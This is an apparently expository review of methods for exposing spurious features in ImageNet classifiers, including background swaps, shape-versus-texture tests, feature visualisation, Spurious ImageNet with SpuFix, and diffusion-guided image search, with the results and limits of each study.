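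The classifier did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so in a second experiment they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and its prediction was the same for every liquid at only 20.7 per cent of viewpoints. Coffee is not part of a mug, so this is good evidence that the classifier relies on a spurious feature. The size of the effect is less certain. Even in an easy pose on a white background, the classifier recognised this 3D mug only 13.4 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for mugs in ImageNet photographs. Many of its predictions were therefore probably close calls that a small difference in the image could change.

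### Rebuilding rendered failures in a real room

A classifier may fail on a rendered image because of the rendering rather than the factor under study. To test this, Leclerc and colleagues made a 3D model of a studio room and collected real objects for which they had 3D models. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They then recreated each scene by placing the real object in the same position, using a phone app to line up the view, and photographed it.

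In 85 per cent of cases, the classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. It had failed on half the renders, so unrelated results would have agreed 50 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher for objects such as the bowl and the sandal than for metal ones such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are hard to render.

This is strong evidence that renders can predict real failures of position and rotation. It covers only one room and one classifier, and "agreement" means only that both predictions were right or both were wrong, even if the wrong labels differed. It also doesn't cover the liquids or the 408 backgrounds, which they did not rebuild. Alcorn and colleagues made a looser check by using their 3D models to reproduce misclassified poses from internet photographs. The cause of a single rendered failure that nobody has rebuilt remains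 uncertain, especially if the object is shiny.

### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Composite images start from real photographs and so avoid most of this problem, but cutting and pasting has side effects, such as rough edges. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", with 450 test images each. They used a program to cut out each object, then pasted it onto the background of another photograph. The new background came from the same class in one set and from a random class in another. Both sets have rough edges, but the background is a reliable clue to the object's class only in the first. The difference in accuracy between the two sets therefore measures how much a classifier relies on the background.

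| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background reliance (second row minus third) | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Without the same-class set, the two networks would seem to rely on the background about equally. Accuracy falls by 19.9 points for the network trained on ImageNet and by 20.7 for the one trained on nine classes when the original photographs are replaced by images with random backgrounds. But the ImageNet network already loses 13.9 of its 19.9 points on backgrounds of the right class, so pasting accounts for most of its fall. The network trained on nine classes relies on the background more than twice as much. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's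 finer classes or larger size explained the difference, and neither explained much of it.

They also removed the objects altogether and filled each hole by repeating a strip of the surrounding background. They avoided generative models because such a model might have learned that insects sit on flowers and added one. The nine-class network still assigned 43.6 per cent of these images to the missing object's class, against 11 per cent for guessing. In many of these cases the background was enough by itself, as with the bird feeder without a hummingbird. But the shape of the hole can still reveal something about the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23 per cent on the images without objects, probably because it could detect the missing object's size.

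For 87.5 per cent of objects in this work, at least one of the available backgrounds made the network misclassify the object as the background's class. This is a worst-case figure. With a random background, the nine-class network was wrong on about 24 per cent of images. The worst backgrounds are still informative, since the most effective insect background made the network misclassify 52 per cent of non-insect objects.

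Another control is to show the cut-out object without a scene, which tests whether it is still recognisable. However, a plain black background is itself unusual and could cause errors, so *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three backgrounds: black, white and a random pattern with roughly the mix of coarse and fine detail found in photographs.

### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

An object's shape and texture are much harder to separate than an object and its background, because they occupy the same part of the picture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture conflict. Their best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence.

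ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image. CNNs were the standard image classifiers at the time, and many researchers believed that they recognised objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Earlier tests in which CNNs failed on silhouettes and line drawings suggested otherwise, but the CNNs might have failed only because they had never trained on anything like those images. So Geirhos and colleagues wanted images that looked more like photographs.

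Geirhos and colleagues made the images by style transfer, which uses the internal features of a trained network. A program adjusts an image's pixels until its features match those of the cat photograph position by position, which preserves the outlines, and the overall statistics of its features, regardless of position, match those of the elephant skin. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as "cat", "clock" and "knife", to produce 1,280 images. All four CNNs they tested had classified the source pictures correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons.

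The shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9 per cent. AlexNet scored 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2 per cent.

Suppose a classifier gives the shape category on 20 of 100 images, the texture category on 60, and some other category on the remaining 20. Its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60), or 25 per cent, which excludes the 20 other answers. A classifier with 2 shape answers, 6 texture answers and 92 others would also score 25 per cent, although it recognises almost nothing in these images.

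Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that their ResNet-50 gave the shape category for 11.7 per cent of images and the texture category for 48.4 per cent. The resulting shape bias of 19.5 per cent excludes the remaining 39.9 per cent of images, for which the network gave neither category.

The score can also rise without much improvement in recognising shapes. When Hermann and colleagues trained the network with some images reduced to their edges, its shape bias rose from 19.5 to 24.8 per cent. Shape answers rose by only 1.1 percentage points, while texture answers fell by 9.5. Even if shape answers had not changed, the score would have reached 23.1 per cent. By contrast, their strongest combination of blur, noise, colour changes, gentler cropping and longer training tripled shape answers to 38.3 per cent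 and raised shape bias to 62.2 per cent. However, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

Both groups traced the bias to the training images rather than to the design of CNNs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 per cent.

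*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) still uses the same formula for this score but usually reports the median over categories, so its figures are not directly comparable with a score pooled over all images.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding. They argue that the conflict images favour texture for CNNs and shape for people. The "texture" includes colour and pieces of outline, and it covers the background as well as the object, so the images contain more texture than shape. The people chose among icons that showed the shapes of the categories.

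Their alternative is to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and see how much accuracy survives. A classifier that relies heavily on a cue should suffer when it is gone. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories, and treated each in four ways:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
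- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

The twenty participants chose from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy for people and five of the twelve networks tested, as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
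|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance. The vision-language model CLIP most resembles people.

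The comparison between columns has a serious weakness because the treatments are not equally strong. In the paper's own measurements, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 18 per cent of the shape information in the image, while an almost identical version of the texture filter left 52 per cent of the texture. A network could lose more accuracy in the second column simply because shuffling removes more of the cue. Ordinary blurring cuts the remaining texture to 35 per cent, but it also damages shape, so there is no easy way to equalise the two treatments.

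Shuffling also creates straight seams across the image. Modern training often includes images with missing or mixed patches, which may teach a network to ignore such seams. Its better score would then have little to do with local shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Drawing similar seams on the image while leaving every tile in place would be a helpful control, like the same-class backgrounds.

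Part of the dispute is about the definition of texture. Geirhos and colleagues count any pattern with the same statistics throughout as a texture, even a picture of many small bottles, and say that such textures can contain local shapes. Burgert and colleagues would count the bottles' outlines as shape. They also reject the idea that a bias towards texture is built into CNNs, as Geirhos and colleagues had before them.

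Leclerc and colleagues put animal skins on rendered teapots, hammers and other objects. This addresses one of the objections, because the texture covers only the object and leaves the background unchanged. ResNet-18's accuracy still fell by 90 to 95 per cent on images it had previously classified correctly, and its answers usually matched the skin better than the object. This supports the original finding, although a zebra skin changes the object's colour as well as its texture.

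Results also differ among suppression experiments. In *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) had used the same ratio of accuracies, with a different texture filter, on 100 ImageNet classes. Weakening texture lowered accuracy more than removing colour or blurring edges. They also showed that the effect of weakening texture depends on which classes the network has to tell apart. They trained networks to tell pigs from cats, dogs and lions, which are all hairy, or from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions, which are not. Weakening the pigs' texture lowered accuracy more in the second task, where hair was enough to identify a pig. Burgert and colleagues found similar variation between fields. Networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, while those for medical images relied more on colour.

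Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both sides. They showed people the cues in the conflict images and found that viewers often disagreed about the textures, with agreement of 0.29 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) against 0.73 for the shapes. When CNNs could choose from all their ImageNet classes, they named the shape in only 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent. The shape bias counts only these two kinds of answer, so it would ignore about three-quarters of the total. Kim, Lee and colleagues also object that the suppression tests of Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for fine texture and still rely on ratios. The objection to ratios is weak, because these ratios compare each network's accuracy on the altered images with its accuracy on the originals and do not discard any answers.

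Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images, with clean shapes from ten groups of classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and clean textures from ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral. They score each image by the rank of the right answer among all the classes: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. The texture preference is the average score for textures divided by the sum of the average scores for shapes and textures. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older conflict images.

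This doesn't show that ResNet-50 has no preference when cues conflict, because each new image presents only one cue. They also chose classes that people and networks recognise easily by the intended cue, aiming to balance the two cues, so a result near one half partly reflects that choice. Comparing different networks on the same images is safer, but the two image sets can still give different results. Adversarially robust models, for example, prefer shape on the conflict images but show no significant change in preference on the new ones. Their shape bias also appears in images generated to make classifiers disagree.

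How the images are built can therefore determine which bias a probe appears to find. Spreading a texture over the background, choosing a gentle filter or selecting classes with distinctive surfaces can each change the result even when the classifier stays the same. The evidence more consistently supports a narrower claim, that older CNNs trained on ImageNet depend heavily on local detail and much less on the overall arrangement of an object. ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when images were cut into nine pieces and shuffled. Geirhos and colleagues also report that a network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right ImageNet class among its top five predictions 70 per cent of the time.

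## Optimising an image from a blank start to expose ImageNet's spurious features

Swapping backgrounds or textures tests only the cues an experimenter already suspects, and few people would think to test a classifier's "freight car" class on graffiti. Activation maximisation doesn't require the experimenter to guess the cue first. A program starts from a blank or random image and changes its pixels to make a chosen number inside the classifier as high as possible. The experimenter then examines the resulting image, called a feature visualisation.

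### Raising a score by changing pixels

The number to be raised can be a class's logit, the activity of one neuron or a combination of several neurons' activities. For each pixel value, the program computes the slope, which is how much the number would rise if that value rose slightly. It then moves all the values a small step in the directions that raise the number and repeats the process, often for hundreds of steps. To keep the pixel values from becoming extreme, it either subtracts a penalty for large values or limits the total change.

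*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the class scores of an ImageNet network in 2013 and obtained ghostly images with repeated parts of the class object. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published "fooling images", which look like static or abstract patterns to people but which networks assigned to ordinary classes with over 99 per cent confidence. So an optimised image can get high confidence without showing anything the classifier uses in photographs.

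Ordinary classifiers tend to produce noise because many tiny changes add up. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the logit changes by 0.01 for each unit of change in a value. If the program shifts every value by 0.01 in the direction that helps, which nobody would notice, the logit rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. This can raise a confidence of 1 in 100,000 to 97 per cent without the program drawing a bird.

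Adversarial training closes off this shortcut. Each training step finds the small change to the picture that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the changed picture. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used a robust network trained against changes of length up to 3, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The invisible change in the example has a length of 3.9, so such a network should respond to it much less. To raise the score, the program optimising the image has to make larger, coordinated changes, and in practice these often form recognisable objects or parts of objects.

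Making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 that Neuhaus and colleagues used is 57.4 per cent accurate on ImageNet, compared with 81.2 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 in their tests. The visualisations therefore come from a weaker classifier than the ones people normally use, so any faults they reveal have to be checked for in ordinary classifiers too.

### Splitting a class score into components

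Optimising the whole "hummingbird" logit would probably produce mostly hummingbirds. The feeder is visible in only about 15 per cent of the class's training images, and part of it in another 15 per cent. To isolate such subgroups, Neuhaus and colleagues split the logit into components, a method they call class-wise neural PCA (principal component analysis). It works as follows for one class:

1. Multiply each of the 2,048 features in the last layer but one by the class's weight for it, so that ψⱼ = wⱼφⱼ. The sum of these products, plus the constant b, is the logit.
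2. Compute ψ for all the training images of the class, about 1,300 of them, and subtract their average, ψ̄.
3. Find the direction v₁ along which the results vary most. Then find v₂, the direction at right angles to v₁ along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction is a list of 2,048 numbers with length 1.
4. For any image x, compute how far it lies from the average along each direction, and multiply this by the sum of the direction's entries:

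αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

The logit is then exactly

logit(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x)

The constant is the average logit of the class's training images, and each α is one component's contribution for this image. Weighting the features first prevents variation in a feature with zero weight for the class from producing a component.

The sum of the entries matters because weighted features can cancel out. With only two features, 5 units along the direction (0.8, 0.6) add 5 × 1.4 = 7 to the logit, while 5 units along (0.6, −0.8) subtract 5 × 0.2 = 1. Training images may vary a lot along the second direction with little effect on the prediction.

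In an invented example, a photograph shows a hummingbird at a feeder. The constant is 4, the feeder component contributes 6 and the other components together contribute 2, so the logit is 12 and half of it comes from the feeder component. The contributions add up exactly, but the name "feeder" is an interpretation. Any other set of directions at right angles to each other would add up to the same logit, so the experimenter still has to find out what each component responds to.

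### Optimising one component from grey

Neuhaus and colleagues start from a uniform grey image g and look for the change δ that maximises one component:

maximise αₗ(g + δ), with the length of δ at most 30

The program takes 200 steps. If a step brings the total change above the limit of 30, the program shortens the change to 30. The limit is low because larger changes can push a feature far beyond its normal strength. In a 224 × 224 picture, a change of length 30 could turn only about 1,200 of the 50,176 pixels from grey to pure black or white, although the program can instead make smaller changes to more pixels.

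Starting from a grey image is a stricter test than starting from a photograph, because the shape of any feeder that appears must come from what the network learned. Optimising a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder may only strengthen the feeder already in it. For one hummingbird component, the visualisation shows a feeder and features of red flowers, but no bird.

The program maximises only the component, not the classifier's confidence in "hummingbird", so high confidence on the finished image is a sign that the feeder may be enough to trigger the class. This is not proof, because the same pixels can also raise other components. A visualisation with low confidence may still show a spurious feature, but probably not a harmful one.

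### Screening a thousand classes

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues generated visualisations for the 128 components with the most variation, about 128,000 images in total. They kept the ten with the highest confidence in the class. For each of these, a machine-learning researcher looked at the visualisation, the five training images with the highest contributions, and heat maps of the areas that mattered most to the component. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

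- The visualisation mainly showed something that was not part of the class.
- All five training images contained the same thing.
- The heat maps were mostly off the class object.

One class took about 45 seconds, so all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked these and removed 15, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

The second check can remove false alarms but cannot recover what the first person missed. The first person spent 45 seconds on each class, an average of 4.5 seconds per component, and so may have missed quite a few. No one reviewed cues that ranked below tenth place or that the robust network did not use. The other 767 classes may therefore have harmful spurious features too.

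### Looking for photographs with the feature alone

Neuhaus and colleagues tested the candidates on real pictures from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs. They sorted the photographs by the component's contribution and went through the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that did not show the class object but that three ordinary networks (ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B) also assigned to the class. For the classes they describe, this left between 77 photographs (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car").

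Graffiti triggered "freight car", and eucalyptus and other plants triggered "koala". One photograph classified as "koala" shows a grasshopper among leaves, even though "grasshopper" is also an ImageNet class. Four networks of different designs agreed, which suggests that the fault comes mainly from the training images, not just the robust network.

Many of the "hummingbird" photographs showed red flowers instead of feeders, partly because OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues found more feeder pictures on Flickr. Parts of these feeders imitate flowers, so the component may respond to red, flower-like objects rather than to feeders themselves. Testing it on photographs of plain seed feeders would help distinguish these possibilities.

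### Scoring other classifiers with Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues then built Spurious ImageNet, a test set of 7,500 real photographs. It covers 100 spurious features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature but not the class object.

The score for a class is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the share of image pairs that the classifier ranks correctly. For the hummingbird class, each pair consists of one of 75 feeder photographs from Spurious ImageNet and one of 50 hummingbird photographs from ImageNet's validation images, which makes 3,750 pairs. A pair is ranked correctly if the classifier is more confident of "hummingbird" for the hummingbird photograph. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The mean AUC is the average over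 the 100 classes.

Larger training sets help. The table shows the mean AUC for networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes, on the full ImageNet collection with about 21,000 classes, or first on the full collection and then on the 1,000 classes.

| Network | 1,000 classes only | Full collection, then 1,000 classes | Full collection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
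| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| BEiT-L | – | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| Swin-L | – | 0.898 | 0.820 |

For ConvNeXt-L, training on the full collection cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 19.7 to 9.0 per cent, even after the network returned to 1,000 classes. The full collection probably helps because it has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network learns to tell them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Returning to 1,000 classes usually undoes part of the gain. Neuhaus and colleagues say this also happened to the Swin networks, but their table shows the opposite.

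Other large training sets gave similar results. A CLIP network fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 0.912, and EVA, a very large network with 89.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, scored 0.919. Accuracy is only a rough guide to this score, since an ordinary ResNet-101 was more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 but scored 0.748, compared with 0.851 for the ResNet-50.

AUC measures only the order of the confidences, so a high AUC can hide a serious fault. If a classifier gave every real quill a confidence of 0.99 in "quill" and every page of handwriting 0.90, its AUC would be perfect, but it would still call every page a quill. ConvNeXt-L comes close to this. Its AUC for "quill" was 0.93 after training on both class lists, yet it labelled over 70 per cent of the handwriting photographs "quill". For "puck" its AUC was 0.69, and it labelled all 75 photographs "puck". Pucks are tiny in ImageNet's pictures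 and sometimes not visible, so the network had learned to recognise hockey players and the edge of the rink instead. A count of wrong predictions should therefore accompany the AUC.

### How the selection of photographs affects the score

Spurious ImageNet includes a photograph only if at least two of the four networks used for selection misclassified it, so their average error rate on the dataset must be at least 50 per cent, however well they classify ordinary pictures of feeders. Like a set of sampled failures, the dataset can therefore show that a failure occurs but not how common it is.

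The selection could also make the four networks used for it look worse than equally good networks that were not used. Scores from related networks show little sign of this. The versions of EfficientNet-B5 trained only on the 1,000 classes scored about 0.83, as did the larger B6 and B7, which were not used in the selection. But related networks probably make many of the same mistakes, so this comparison cannot rule out an advantage for a network of a very different design.

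A newer classifier could also score well because its faults differ from those of the networks used to select the photographs. Photographs that fool only the newer classifier would never have entered the dataset. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) reports a milder form of the problem, in which some of the dataset's photographs do not fool other classifiers. This is expected, because the selection rule accepted a photograph even if it failed to fool two of the four networks.

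### Results for newer models

The more recent results are mostly for vision-language models and use other measures. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) asked chat models whether each Spurious ImageNet photograph showed the class object. The correct answer was always no. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Model | Spurious ImageNet | Random ImageNet photographs without the object |
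|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2 | 11.0 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 12.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The spurious feature made a false "yes" five to eleven times as likely. These rates can't be converted into AUCs. The yes/no question is also easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, because the model can answer no.

Qwen3.5, a small model from 2026, answered "yes" for 18.8 per cent of photographs with a misleading cue and 1.9 per cent of those without. That test covered the same 100 classes but used different photographs. Hosseini and colleagues picked the cue with the largest effect for each model and class, which inflates the difference, and they warn against using such results to rank models. All five models they tested are small or old by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

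*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe et al., 2025) used 50 of the features to compare two ways of classifying with CLIP. Matching an image to a written class name was more robust to spurious features than training a final layer on CLIP's image features. This suggests that the final training on ImageNet brings back some of the dependence on spurious features, and may explain why the fine-tuned CLIP classifiers had no clear advantage. But matching to text did much worse than a trained final layer when class names were ambiguous, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and when the picture contained writing.

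### Removing a component with SpuFix

Because the logit is a sum, Neuhaus and colleagues can remove the contribution of a known spurious feature without retraining. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts the component's contribution when it is positive and leaves it alone when it is negative:

corrected logit = logit − max(α, 0), for each spurious component of the class

In the invented example, suppose the exponentials of the other classes' logits sum to e³, about 20. An image of an empty feeder has the same feeder component as before, but its other components contribute −4 because there is no bird.

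| Photograph | Logit | Confidence | Corrected logit | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 | 0.9999 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Empty feeder | 4 + 6 − 4 = 6 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

The correction works here because the classifier can recognise the class from the bird alone. If it had learned only the feeder, removing that component would leave it unable to recognise the class.

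For the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and improved 95 of the 100 classes. The AUC for "flagpole" rose from 0.279 to 0.819. An AUC below 0.5 means the network was usually more confident of "flagpole" for a flag without a pole than for a real flagpole. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. Neuhaus and colleagues regard part of this loss as a benefit, because the cropped test images for classes such as "puck" often leave out the object, and the network had classified those images correctly only by relying on the surroundings.

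Applying SpuFix to another classifier requires finding the direction in that classifier's weighted features that best tracks the original component over the class's training images. The gains are much smaller, with ConvNeXt-L trained on 1,000 classes rising from 0.803 to 0.819 and EVA from 0.919 to 0.925. *Corner Cases* (2025) adds that less is known about how well such methods work when the object's size or position changes.

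The large gain for the robust network is partly circular, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs for their high contributions from a component that SpuFix subtracts. They therefore collected ten new photographs for each of three classes without using any network's output.

| Class and feature in the photographs | Wrong predictions before | After SpuFix | Average confidence before | After SpuFix |
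|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird (feeder) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola (buildings and canal) | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole (US flag) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Errors fell from 21 to 7 out of 30, so the correction works beyond the photographs the component selected. The 21 errors before the correction also show that these features trigger the wrong class in most unselected photographs, at least for the robust network and these three classes.

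### Salient ImageNet's longer list

Singla and Feizi had already searched ImageNet for spurious features using single neurons. For each class, they took the five neurons of a robust network that contributed most, on average, to the class's logit. Five paid workers viewed the images that most activated each neuron, along with heat maps and optimised versions, and decided by majority vote whether the neuron responded to the main object or to something else. In 232 classes, the workers judged 160 of 1,160 neurons to be spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues put this search's total for all of ImageNet at 630 spurious features in 357 classes, nearly twice the 322 features they found themselves.

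Singla and Feizi's list is longer because their criteria were weaker, as they wanted to find any spurious feature, harmful or not. Their workers relied mainly on heat maps, and the optimised images started from training photographs that already contained the feature. These images still help when a heat map is ambiguous. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and optimisation strengthened the wires.

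Singla and Feizi also tested for a different effect by adding noise to the spurious region of a photograph and measuring how much accuracy fell. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on the duck lowered it by less than 5. This shows that the classifier relies on the surroundings to recognise a drake, but not that the surroundings are a harmful spurious feature.

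Different neurons can also pick out the same images. For "badger", three of the five neurons had the same five top images. For "groom", four neurons responded to very similar pictures, but the workers voted that three were spurious and one was a genuine part of the class. Principal components overlap less because each must be at right angles to the others. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to Singla and Feizi's network, the worst class for neurons had 28 pairs of identical top images, while the worst class for components had 10.

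Salient ImageNet reports a spurious feature for 54 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, but none for the other 46, which include "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". It reports one for 357 ImageNet classes in total, so a random set of 100 classes would include about 36 of them. The two methods therefore agree more often than they would by chance, but each probably misses many features.

### Whether a visualisation can mislead

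Geirhos and colleagues object that feature visualisations are not reliable evidence of how a network handles photographs. They began by adding a small circuit to a network to detect whether the input is a photograph or an optimised image. The altered unit responds to feathers in photographs, but for optimised images it passes on the signal of a unit that responds to doughnuts. Optimisation starts from noise, which the detector classifies as artificial, so every step leads towards a doughnut. When they altered the whole last layer this way, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a second method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation, with no loss of accuracy.

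Most researchers have no reason to suspect such tampering, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary network, Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activity for photographs of a class with the activity for the visualisation of that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. Until then, the network processed a cat visualisation and a cat photograph about as differently as it would photographs of a cat and an aeroplane.

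They also proved that better optimisation can't solve the problem in general. Suppose that two neurons both respond most strongly, with a value of 10, to the same image of a feeder. For an ordinary photograph of a feeder, one could respond with 9 and the other with 0, and their visualisations would still be identical. Even with a neural network's highest and lowest values and the images that produce them, no method can guarantee a better prediction for other images than the midpoint of the two values. This is a worst-case result, so visualisations may often be informative in practice. Geirhos and colleagues accept them for exploration but not for confirmation.

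Neuhaus and colleagues mostly follow that advice, since they use photographs for confirmation. If a tampered network produced a doughnut for "feather", it would not give photographs of doughnuts that label, and the experimenter would drop the idea. It also doesn't matter here whether the network processes the visualisation strangely, because it processes the photographs in the normal way. The photographs therefore answer the objection well for a claim such as "empty feeders can trigger 'hummingbird'".

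Photographs do not help with features that the visualisations fail to show. Neuhaus and colleagues chose ten components per class by the confidence of their visualisations, and looked for photographs only if a person then saw something suspicious. If someone had altered the network so that the visualisation showed a bird instead of a feeder, the experimenter would never search for feeders. A feature can also be missed without tampering if optimising from a grey image produces an unrepresentative visualisation. An auditor who receives a network from someone else therefore can't treat visualisations with nothing suspicious in them as evidence that the network has no spurious features.

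Photographs selected by a network can also lead us to misname what it responds to. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show how easily this happens with directions in a ResNet-50's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier to recognise a concept such as "horse" from that activity, and collected pictures without horses that it wrongly accepted. Then they trained a second classifier with only those pictures as its examples of horses. Over 148 concepts, classifiers trained on the wrongly accepted pictures reached 74 per cent accuracy on real examples, against 81 per cent for the original classifiers. A direction can seem to represent an object while responding largely to things that appear near it.

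A "feeder" component may respond to red plastic or blurred greenery rather than to the feeder, and a search through 9 million photographs can find 75 feeders that happen to appear with that cue. The 30 photographs collected without any network's help are better evidence, because nobody chose them for their effect. Ten such photographs for each of the 100 features would be only 1,000 in total, and would also give a rough error rate for each feature. Editing the feeder out of each feeder photograph and classifying the edited image would test whether the feeder itself was responsible.

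## Steering an image generator with the classifier's own output

Editing the feeder out of a thousand photographs by hand would take days. An image generator guided by the classifier's output can make such edits automatically. The results look far more natural than images optimised pixel by pixel, but they are harder to interpret. Both networks shape every picture, so a visible change may come from the generator rather than the classifier.

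### Passing the gradient through a generator

When a generator makes the image from latent numbers, the chain rule converts the pixel slopes used in activation maximisation into slopes for those numbers:

slope for latent number j = sum over all pixels i of (slope of the score for pixel i) × (slope of pixel i for latent number j)

Changing one latent number usually changes many pixels together, for instance by darkening the whole background. The program can't easily use these numbers to make the thousands of tiny, unrelated pixel changes that fool an ordinary classifier, so it has to raise the score mostly with changes that the generator has learned to draw.

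Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, apply this to Stable Diffusion, with the objective

maximise S(D(z₀(z_T, C₁ … C_T, ∅₁ … ∅_T)))

Here z_T is the initial noise and T is the number of denoising steps. C_t is the encoded prompt at step t, and ∅_t is an encoded empty prompt, which Stable Diffusion contrasts with C_t to strengthen the prompt's effect. Denoising turns all of these into a compressed image z₀, and the decoder D turns z₀ into pixels. S can be any score that has a slope, such as a class confidence or a neuron's activity. The denoising makes no random choices after the initial noise, so the same inputs always give the same image. The search for images on which two classifiers disagree runs as follows:

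1. Draw random noise and encode a prompt such as "a photograph of a waffle iron".
2. Run 25 denoising steps and decode the result into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels.
3. Take 16 random crops of the picture, add a little noise to each, run the classifiers on them and average the scores.
4. Compute the slope of the average back through the classifiers, the decoder and all 25 steps.
5. Adjust the noise and the encoded prompts, then return to step 2, for 15 rounds in all.

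The adjusted prompts no longer have to correspond to any words, so the search can reach pictures that nobody would think to describe.

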